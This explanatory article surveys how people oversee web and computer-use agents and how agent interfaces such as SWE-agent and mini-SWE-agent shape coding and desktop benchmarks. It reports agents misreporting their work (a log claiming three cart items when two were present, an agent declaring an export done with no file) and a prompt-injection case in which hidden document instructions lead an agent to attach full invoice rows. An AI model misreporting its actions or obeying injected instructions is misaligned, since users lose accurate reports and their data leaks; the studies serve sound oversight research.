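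While Magentic-UI's agent works, one half of the window lists its actions in text and the other half shows the live browser. The person can take control at any point by clicking in the browser, and can hand it back later. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* also describes takeover as a way to demonstrate a step. The agent can ask for help, for example when a site requires proof that the visitor is human. The person and the agent share the browser, but only the agent can write and run code, so Magentic-UI is only partly a shared interface.

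The agent needs the person's approval before some actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or place an order, so the system uses a language model to decide whether each click needs approval. Afterwards the person can read the trace, which groups the agent's actions under the steps of the plan and links them to stored screenshots.

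Commercial agents offer similar controls. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, users could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop it, and it asked permission before consequential actions. On certain sites, users had to supervise the agent in a "watch mode", according to OpenAI's help pages. The software vendor Spur reports that ChatGPT Work replaced this agent in July 2026, and that the replacement pauses for sign-ins and asks before bookings or payments.

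Users of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can approve every action, let Claude check its own actions and ask when necessary, or skip approvals. According to Anthropic, the extension's side panel starts with Claude checking its own actions, and Claude doesn't present a plan for approval there. By default, these users therefore approve less than Magentic-UI's users do.

Good advice can help an agent considerably. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and working with files. A language model with a human-written solution plan simulated the user. The agent answered 30.3% of the questions alone and 51.9% with the simulated user. It asked for help on only 10% of the questions. However, the simulated user supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions, when the agent gave none. It also had the plan from the start, while a real user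 first has to notice that something is wrong.

### Wrong results that people accepted

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people notice a computer-use agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once, with all its controls available. They could change the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, many of the final results were wrong:

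| Task | Wrong final results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These figures leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The scoring was also generous, since it accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

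In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching.

The one wrong pizza order shows how this can happen even when checking is easy. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent reported in its log that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have opened the cart with a click, in a browser they already knew how to use, but nothing in the log gave them a reason to.

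Mozannar and colleagues report more from what appear to be the same sessions. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site but decided to trust it without checking. Most participants complained that the agent was slow, and several wanted to do something else while it ran. One said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

### When the method looks reasonable

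The second study tested whether a better summary would help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants finished tasks and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study. The full trace was always available, along with one of three summaries that the researchers had made by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A short text explained the answer, with links from its claims to screenshots.
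- A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, and what the agent had assumed. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered only Fridays. For a museum membership, one assumption might be that the family won't bring guests.

Participants caught the wrong answer in 9 of 23 judgments (39%) with the flowchart, 12 of 23 (52%) with the linked text and 15 of 23 (65%) with the specification. Each summary came with its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others.

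When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's method looked reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." Another said they double-check when the agent takes a different path than they would. Both judged the agent by their own knowledge of the task, which a shared interface is supposed to make possible. For example, someone who has looked up ticket prices knows to use the official site and check the age limits, and can notice when an agent does neither.

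But this standard mostly applies to the method, and an agent can follow a sensible method and still get a detail wrong. Someone watching can miss a detail that they would have to deal with if they did the task themselves. For example, a person can't work out the aquarium savings without finding the youth price, but they can read the whole trace without noticing that the agent never found it.

### Attention follows the agent

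Watching an agent also affects what people look at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, interface designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. They built 16 websites modelled on popular shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern, and first tested six agents on them.

The agents often avoided a trick without showing that they had recognised it, for instance by picking the first reasonably priced product. Recognising a problem didn't always help them avoid it. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted a duplicate item in its shopping cart but still went on to the checkout.

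Next, 22 people did eight of the tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, the agent that had done best in the first part, on the other eight. They watched recordings of Operator alongside its text log. They could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement. They couldn't take over the browser, so the study tests only watching and approving.

Supervision did at least as well as working alone in 14 of the 16 tasks. People avoided the trick more often in ten of them, and in the other four everyone avoided it both ways. In the remaining two tasks, supervisors did slightly worse. Some of the results were:

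| Design | People alone | People supervising | Operator's own behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Claims about what other buyers chose | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded checkbox | 46% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
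| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the two declines amount to roughly one person each.

Much of the improvement came from the agent. Operator avoided 11 of the 16 tricks by itself, and supervisors avoided over 90% of the tricks in those tasks. In the five tasks where Operator stopped to ask, the outcome depended on the supervisor, and avoidance rates ranged from 25% to 82%. Supervisors also often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This let them avoid a trick they hadn't noticed, but left the task unfinished.

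People noticed less when they supervised Operator. They reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had picked. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and said they would not have chosen that product. This person needed to see the alternatives to judge the choice, and would have come across them while shopping alone.

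The display made supervision harder. Eight people described switching between the text and the video and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues suggest putting the agent's reasons on the web page itself, with marks showing which sections it had read and which options it had considered. They also want agents to hand over control when instructions are ambiguous or several options are acceptable, as well as before a purchase.

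### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Users could click on a requirement or assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with a copy of Magentic-UI's usual display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser and had about five minutes per answer. They rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7. The paper's percentages and averages imply these counts:

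| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper reports these differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations (the typical spread of the individual results) and makes a small correction for sample size:

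$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2 - 2) - 1}\right) \times \frac{\text{new average} - \text{old average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

People caught wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new display. With 13 judgments on each side and a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, the effect size g is -0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

A medium effect in such a small sample could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time runs from -1.54 to 0.12, so the data fit anything from a very large saving to a slight delay. Over all judgments, including those where participants missed an error or the answer was correct, the effect on time was only -0.29. For accuracy, g was 0.18, which comes from just two more correct judgments out of 48. In both, participants accepted a right answer, so they caught no more errors with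 the new display.

The largest effect (g = 0.85) was on participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer. Its interval, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The estimate is based on 11 judgments per display, some from the same people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

With the usual display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new display they were about equally sure of both. If the effect is real, the new display removes a useful warning sign. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a related problem when people reviewed agent-written code. They were about equally confident across tasks, even though they caught far more defects in some than in others.

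Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers filled in the display by hand from the agent's trace and kept its mistakes, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the trace still got a tick. In the pizza task, the false line about three items would have become a green tick, which is even easier to believe.

The browser may also have hidden a difference between the displays, because many participants used it to redo the task themselves. This is a good way to check an answer, but it means doing the work the agent was supposed to save, and several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

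Participants wanted to correct the lists as well as read them. Three disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest letting people edit the requirements during planning, having automated judges track those requirements while the agent works, and letting the agent continue from a corrected step. Automated judges would make mistakes too, so a working version of this design would need another test.

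### Deciding when to look

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study in which six of eight participants said that being able to take over still left them unsure when to check. When they found a wrong result at the end, they usually went back through the trace from the beginning to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the steps that followed.

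The later a person notices an agent's mistake, the more steps the agent has to redo. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 8 of 30. It has to redo 23 steps if the person checks only at the end, but only three if the person checks every ten steps and spots the mistake at step 10. Each check also takes time, so the researchers built a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

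Another approach is to predict when a person will want to step in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent they could pause and override. The ten tasks that everyone did took 8.7 steps on average, of which people took 1.6 themselves. They stepped in to correct mistakes, break the agent out of loops and operate menus it couldn't handle. Some stepped in because they hadn't known what to ask for until they saw the agent at work. For example, a person might ask for toothpaste and mention the brand they want only when the agent picks a different one.

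Some people made a quick correction and handed control back, while others stepped in late and finished the task themselves. Guo and colleagues trained models on these records to predict the next intervention. When they added the models to a working agent, users rated it 36.8% more useful.

These predictions can't make up for what supervisors overlook, because steps where nobody intervened are labeled in the training data as ones where the agent should carry on. If the agent estimates a youth price and nobody notices, that step becomes an example of when not to ask.

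### What people see when they approve an action

An approval request solves the timing problem by stopping the agent at a particular step, but people don't always agree on which steps need one. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, six of the 12 participants thought adding an item to a cart shouldn't need approval, while several wanted to approve payments. Some also wanted an option besides yes and no that let them tell the agent what to do instead.

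*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) advises developers not to treat a long run of approvals as a sign of trust, because it may reflect habit or fatigue. It suggests showing users whether they could undo an action, so that deleting a recoverable file looks different from making a permanent change.

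Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action if the request shows only the next step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can't tell from the request that anything is wrong.

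Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions with four versions of the agent's request. With a plain description of the next action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log lowered it to 32.5%. The last version added a statement of the combined effect, such as that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and people approved 24.2%.

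It is uncertain whether the combined statement reduced unsafe approvals more than the full log did, as the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Most of the benefit came from the additional information, but reading it took time. The median decision took 16 seconds with the plain request, 39 with the full log and 33 with the combined statement. People also became slightly more likely to refuse safe requests.

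Unlike the display with green ticks, the combined statement shows people what will happen but leaves them to decide whether it is allowed. People's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the combined statement than with the log. Its facts come from a separate program that records the agent's actions and their effects, not from the agent's description of them. Such a program could have caught the missing item in the pizza order if it had read the cart.

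The statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the statement. A single typed command can hide even more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

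## SWE-agent: an interface designed for the model

Coding agents do much of their work by typing commands of that kind into a shell, the program that runs them on a Linux computer. Programmers designed the shell for other programmers, but in 2024 a group at Princeton University argued that language models are a new kind of user and need software designed for them.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) note in *SWE-agent* that people can write software in a bare shell, but for complex work most prefer an editor that marks errors and makes it easy to move around the code. Such editors suit people, who can take in a screen at a glance and skip what doesn't matter. The models of the time read screens poorly, and a model has to process all the text it receives, which costs money and can distract it from the relevant part. Yang and colleagues therefore designed an "agent-computer interface", their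 term for the commands a model can use and the rules for how the computer responds. They did not change the model.

By then, developers also had one less reason to make interfaces that people could use. WebGPT's browser had to work for people because GPT-3 needed thousands of human demonstrations to learn to use it. GPT-4 Turbo, the main model in SWE-agent, could use the SWE-agent interface with just documentation and one worked example in its instructions.

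### The commands

At each step, the model writes a short explanation and one command. It can use ordinary shell commands as well as these:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `open <path>` | Shows up to 100 lines of a file |
| `goto <line>`, `scroll_down`, `scroll_up` | Moves the 100-line window |
| `find_file <name>` | Finds files by name |
| `search_dir <text>` | Lists the files in a folder that contain the text |
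| `search_file <text>` | Lists the matching lines in one file |
| `edit <first>:<last> <new text>` | Replaces those lines in the open file |
| `create <name>` | Creates a file and opens it |
| `submit` | Hands in the changes and ends the task |

In a plain shell, the command `cat` prints a whole file, which may run to thousands of lines. Other commands can print just lines 1 to 100, but the model then has to work out the next range and write another command. SWE-agent's viewer tracks the position in the file, numbers every line and shows how many lines are above and below the window.

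If a search finds more than 50 results, it returns none of them and suggests a narrower search. `search_dir` lists only file names and the number of matches in each because, according to Princeton NLP, showing more context around each match confused the model.

The `edit` command uses the viewer's line numbers, so the model can replace several lines in one step and immediately see the new version. After each edit to a Python file, a linter checks the code for errors such as wrong indentation or an undefined name. If the edit introduced an error, SWE-agent undoes it and shows the model the error, the rejected version and the original. When Yang and colleagues left out the rejected version, the model repeated the same faulty command more often.

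The linter also blocks some sensible edits. In one of the paper's examples, the model tries to delete an input called `orientation_strategy` from the first lines of a function. The linter rejects this because later lines still use the name. The model has to delete the later uses first or change everything in one edit, but the function is too long to fit in the window.

Other rules control what the model receives after each command. A shell prints nothing when it successfully deletes a file, so models often ran extra commands to find out what had happened. SWE-agent therefore adds a message saying that the command succeeded without output. To save space, it also replaces all but the last five results with a note of how many lines it left out.

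### Fixing one bug

Yang and colleagues tested the agent on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent receives a written report and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's change solves the problem without breaking anything else.

One report concerns Requests, a library for sending requests to websites. A request includes a method such as GET, and some programs supply it as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`. The library turned this into text by including the `b` and the quotation marks, so the website received a method that doesn't exist and answered "404 Not Found". SWE-agent fixed the bug in ten steps, shown here with the results summarised in square brackets:

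```
find_file "sessions.py"       [two matches, one in a build folder]
open requests/sessions.py     [lines 1 to 100 of 671]
search_file "builtin_str"     [two matches, on lines 16 and 428]
goto 428                      [the code around line 428]
edit 428:428 ...              [one line becomes four]
create reproduce_issue.py     [an empty file]
edit 1:1 ...                  [a 16-line test script]
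python reproduce_issue.py     [status code 200, meaning success]
rm reproduce_issue.py         [no output]
submit
```

Apart from a comment, the new code at line 428 reads:

```
if isinstance(method, bytes):
    method = method.decode('ascii')
method = builtin_str(method)
```

The agent's fix passed the hidden tests. The project's own programmers had fixed the bug by changing one line to call `to_native_string`, an existing function that does the same thing. Yang and colleagues note that ignoring existing functions can make code harder to maintain. The record shows that the agent had this function's name in its history when it wrote the fix, because the first window it opened included line 21 of `sessions.py`, which imports the function.

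The record also shows that the agent ran its test script only after editing the code, although it was instructed to reproduce the bug first. The script's success therefore doesn't show that the edit fixed the bug.

### Separating the interface from interaction

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 3.8% for the previous best system, which used Claude 3 Opus and was not interactive. In that system, a search program picked files that shared words with the issue report, and the model wrote a fix in one attempt without running anything. The older system solved only 1.3% with GPT-4 Turbo, and SWE-agent solved 10.5% with Claude 3 Opus.

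These comparisons combine two changes, because SWE-agent gave the model a chance to explore and try things out as well as new commands. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested an agent that had only the ordinary shell. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo's results were:

| Set-up | Solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Plain shell | 11.0% | $1.46 |
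| SWE-agent | 18.0% | $1.67 |

When the instructions included a worked example, interaction through a plain shell added 8.3 percentage points, and the special interface added another 7.0. Without the example, the shell agent solved 7.3% and SWE-agent 16.3%, so interaction added only 4.7 points and the interface 9.0. The paper's introduction gives the interface's advantage as 10.7 points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had the example.

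Some of the advantage may also come from tuning. Yang and colleagues refined SWE-agent by studying its failures on practice problems, and wrote tips into its instructions to prevent common mistakes. They adapted the shell agent from an earlier project.

They then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
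| `edit` without the linter | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
| Window of 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Whole file instead of a window | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |

Six runs of the full version solved between 17.3% and 18.7%, so most of these drops are much larger than the variation between runs. The version without `edit` did no better than the plain shell, even though it still had the viewer and the search commands.

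The search experiments support the group's argument most directly. Many editors for people show matches one at a time, with buttons or keys to move between them. A person stops when the remaining matches look irrelevant. With the same kind of search, the model tended to go through every match until it used up its budget or context window, and it did better with no special search tool.

The linter helped, but many agents still got stuck on editing. The linter rejected at least one edit in just over half of all attempts on the full benchmark. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one rejection. Repeated editing errors accounted for 23% of failures on SWE-bench Lite. In 52% of failures, the agent's fix was wrong or too narrow, and better commands can do little to correct a mistaken idea of what the code should do.

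### Back to the ordinary shell

In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, which has none of these special commands. The model writes commands for Bash, a common Linux shell, and the program runs them. According to the SWE-bench site, mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by experts. Its core is about 100 lines of code, although Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000.

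*Nano SWE Agent*, the project description for mini-SWE-agent, explains why the developers moved away from special tools. They had emphasized these tools heavily in 2024, but a year later models were capable enough to do without most of them. A plain shell is also easier to set up because it doesn't require installing extra commands on each test computer. Researchers who train a model with a plain shell are also less likely to fit the model to one unusual set of commands.

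They also stopped keeping a shell session open between commands. According to mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ*, it was hard to tell when a command in an open session had finished, and a bad command could crash the session. Each command now runs separately, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command, and the model has to specify the folder again. Some models, including Claude, do this without being told.

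With mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard last updated in September 2026. The SWE-bench team also uses mini-SWE-agent for a leaderboard that gives every model the same plain shell, so that it compares the models rather than the software built around them.

### Why the scores no longer mean much

These scores show that a plain shell is enough to do very well on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark is no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some tests reject correct fixes. Experienced programmers reviewed 138 problems for OpenAI that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description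 never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it names the function something else. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

The problems and their solutions are also public, and some of them were in models' training data. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint.

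The two faults together make the highest scores hard to interpret. The reviewers found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82, unless someone has since repaired them. It could pass them by remembering the original fix or by guessing what the tests require. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum.

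### Using the commands and reading the record

SWE-agent's interface was made for a model, but a person could type the same commands in the same shell. The commands are short English words, and the results are plain text. Few people would choose to work this way, because they would have to read files through a 100-line window and retype a whole line, with the right number of spaces, to change one letter. The agent's changes are in ordinary files, so a person taking over could use any editor instead.

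Some features designed for the model also help a person checking its work. After each accepted edit, the record shows the new lines within the surrounding code. The shell's `sed` command can change a file without printing anything, so a reader has to work out the result.

Other features make the record easier to misread. `edit` acts on whichever file is open, as Audacity's naming command acts on whichever tracks are selected. In the Requests example, the agent created its test script and then wrote `edit 1:1`, but the status line just before that command still named `sessions.py` as the open file. Someone relying on the status line would think the agent had overwritten the first line of `sessions.py`, which is part of the library. An auditor also has to remember that the model could no longer see the older results, even if the saved record contains them.

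With mini-SWE-agent, the record is the same text the model received, and no command depends on an open file or an earlier change of directory. This makes it easier to tell what information the model had when it acted. But the model now has to edit files with general shell commands, and a single command can contain a whole script, which a reader must understand as a program.

### Was the advantage temporary?

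The need for a special interface may have been temporary, because SWE-agent's commands made up for particular weaknesses in the model. GPT-4 Turbo had trouble with line numbers and indentation, and long outputs distracted it. Newer models manage well enough without these commands that the developers now recommend mini-SWE-agent as the default. They suggest the original mainly to people who need particular tools or want to experiment with them.

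Vals AI's results also show no benefit in accuracy from more elaborate agents. It tested two models both with mini-SWE-agent and with commercial coding agents:

| Model | Agent | Solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
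| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

Claude Code and Codex solved fewer problems but were about four times as fast and cost less than half as much. The tools may explain this, or the commercial agents may have let the model reason for less time. The faults in the benchmark also make small differences in accuracy unreliable.

These results don't rule out a benefit from special commands today. Vals AI lists no recent model with SWE-agent's original commands, and a model that already solves 97% of the problems has almost no room to improve. Tailored tools remain in use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", describes a set-up with two file-editing tools in addition to Bash. The research group includes them because they are associated with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, other developers often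 adopt them, and they have lasted through several generations of models. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its set-up in February 2026, but it changed the test environment and token limits at the same time. By contrast, all current entries on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of tasks written from scratch, use mini-SWE-agent, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

Shortening the history can still save a lot of processing. An agent with a full history sends everything so far to the model at every step. If each step adds $k$ tokens, then $n$ steps require the model to process

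$$k + 2k + \cdots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per step and 40 steps, that is 820,000 tokens. If the agent kept only the last five results, as SWE-agent does, the total would be about 190,000, leaving out the instructions and the short notes that replace older results. Providers can reduce the cost of a full history by storing the work already done on text that hasn't changed, so the saving in money is smaller than these totals suggest.

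*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also calls agent-computer interfaces transitional, but it argues that developers should redesign software so that machines can call it directly, rather than return agents to human tools. This redesign would make an extra layer for agents unnecessary. On this view, SWE-agent did not change the model's environment enough.

In coding, the commands that corrected GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes look largely temporary, while editing tools and ways of limiting the history may still save enough time and money to be worth keeping. But returning to human tools was easy in coding because programmers already had a text interface that could do almost everything. Many desktop programs have no such interface, so researchers have had to build one before they could run matched tests comparing use of the screen with typed commands.

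## The same tasks through the screen, commands and APIs

Zhou and colleagues published a test of this kind in June 2026, with 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. They started from tasks that already had verifiers and kept the programs for which CLI-Anything, an open-source project, offers typed commands. The GUI agents and command-line agents had the same instructions, starting files and verifiers. The GUI agents could act only through the program's windows. The command-line agents could read files but had to make every change with CLI-Anything commands. If they found no suitable command, they had to declare the task infeasible.

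The ban on editing files stops agents from bypassing a program and rewriting its project file with a script, which a good coding agent can often do. Otherwise, the test would partly have measured programming skill. The ban also makes the command-line scores depend heavily on how good the commands are.

### One model, two interfaces

The best GUI agent, which used GPT-5.4, passed every check on 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, Codex with the newer GPT-5.5, did so on 48.2%. On average, the GUI agent took 456 seconds per task and the command-line agent took 188.

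Because these two agents use different models, their results don't isolate the effect of the interface. Zhou and colleagues also tested three models both ways:

| Model | Success by screen | Success by commands | Time by screen | Time by commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |

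Each model completed about twice as many tasks through the screen as through commands. Commands reduced the time taken by between 15% (Sonnet 4.6) and 44% (GPT-5.4), which is less than the difference between the leading agents. Some of the leading command-line agent's speed therefore came from its newer model.

The averages don't show how much results varied between programs. In the game editor Godot, GPT-5.5 using commands completed every task, while GPT-5.4 using the screen completed 84%. In RenderDoc, a tool for inspecting computer graphics, GPT-5.5 completed only 10% with commands, while GPT-5.4 completed 51% on the screen.

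Commands could also be better for work that looks visual. One task asks for a four-page diagram in the drawing program draw.io, with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. Every command-line agent completed it, because the commands could add a shape or connect two shapes directly. The GUI agents all failed because they had to place and label each shape by hand, and ran out of steps with much of the diagram still missing.

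### Adding the missing commands

To find out how much the choice of commands mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the commands' code with the verifiers' code. For each check in a verifier, the model worked out whether any command could reliably produce the saved result the check requires. The existing commands could do so for only 37.6% of the checks.

GPT-5.5 then wrote or repaired commands until they could satisfy every check, and the agent attempted the tasks again. The agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, ten points above the best GUI agent. The average time fell from 188 to 163 seconds, which suggests that the agent's earlier speed did not come only from giving up quickly when it found no command.

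The 69.3% is an upper bound because GPT-5.5 could read the verifiers while it wrote the commands. A developer preparing commands for real use doesn't know which operations the next task will need or what someone will check in the saved file. Zhou and colleagues did not test the repaired commands on new tasks. Their result estimates how well this agent could do if no commands were missing, so comparing it with the GUI agent's 59.1% would be unfair.

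Even with commands for every check, the agent failed 31% of the tasks. It completed 35% of the web tasks, no more than with the original commands, while the GUI agent completed 88%. Going by the percentages, it also completed two fewer spreadsheet tasks and three fewer document tasks than before, which could be chance.

### How the two kinds of agent fail

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed attempts by each of the two leading agents. A missing or faulty command was the main cause of 94% of the command-line failures. In one task, the agent had to relabel four objects in FreeCAD, a program for designing parts. The command for opening the document was written for CLI-Anything's own file format and crashed on FreeCAD's, so the agent declared the task infeasible.

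GUI agents rarely lacked an operation they needed, but they had trouble carrying it out. In 61% of their failures, they did steps in the wrong order, missed a confirmation or stopped too early. In the other 39%, they couldn't find the right menu or setting or didn't use it correctly. One agent added three labels to a podcast in Audacity, opened the label export window and reported that it was done, but there was no exported file.

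Better directions did little to prevent these failures. Zhou and colleagues gave the GPT-5.4 GUI agent instructions naming the menus, buttons and order of steps for 176 tasks. Its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. The instructions evidently saved the agent time looking for controls but did not make it much more reliable at using them.

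A program's windows also fill in details that a command-line agent has to supply. In another FreeCAD task, the agent had to add a sphere and change its label to "Planet". FreeCAD gives each object an internal name as well as a label, and adding a sphere through the menus automatically sets the internal name to "Sphere". The command-line agent used "Planet" for both. The verifier looked for an object with the internal name "Sphere" and failed the attempt. Both agents received the same instruction, but it never mentioned an internal name, so the verifier favoured the agent using the screen.

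### What newer software does for agents

The quality of a program's commands can matter as much as the choice between commands and the screen. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) studied this in *A Decade in a Day* by giving agents old and new releases of six desktop programs, four releases of each. The agents wrote code using each program's SDK (software development kit), the set of functions it offers to programmers. The benchmark, DeskIF-Bench, has 255 tasks, and only the program's release changed between tests, while the tasks, agent and verifiers stayed the same.

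One task in QGIS, a program for geographic data, is to make a map that colours countries by GDP in intervals of equal width. If each interval is 2 trillion dollars wide and the largest economy produces 21 trillion, the map needs eleven classes: 0 to 2 trillion, 2 to 4 trillion, and so on. In QGIS 3.10, the agent had to work out these classes, create each one and assemble them into a map style through a long series of poorly documented calls. It failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. In QGIS 3.44, which has an operation that creates all the classes from the interval width, the same agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 input tokens.

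Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six programs. The largest gains were in QGIS, where Haiku's completion rate rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek's from 41% to 69%. In Impress, a presentation program, the gains were 19 and 18 percentage points, respectively. A task counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded, so these rates are higher than single-attempt rates would be.

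The two models seem to have benefited from different improvements in QGIS. On tasks they completed in every release, Haiku used 30% fewer operations with the newest release but spent as many turns finding out what the SDK offered. DeepSeek spent 31% fewer turns on this but used slightly more operations. The study's design can't rule out that the models also knew some releases better than others from their training.

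The developers of these programs hadn't made the improvements for AI agents. Clearer descriptions and operations closer to what a user wants to achieve help human programmers too. Wu and colleagues also found that official manuals were a poor substitute for a clear interface. Giving four models the manuals changed their overall success rates by less than two points, and three of the four did slightly worse.

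### Generating commands from the program itself

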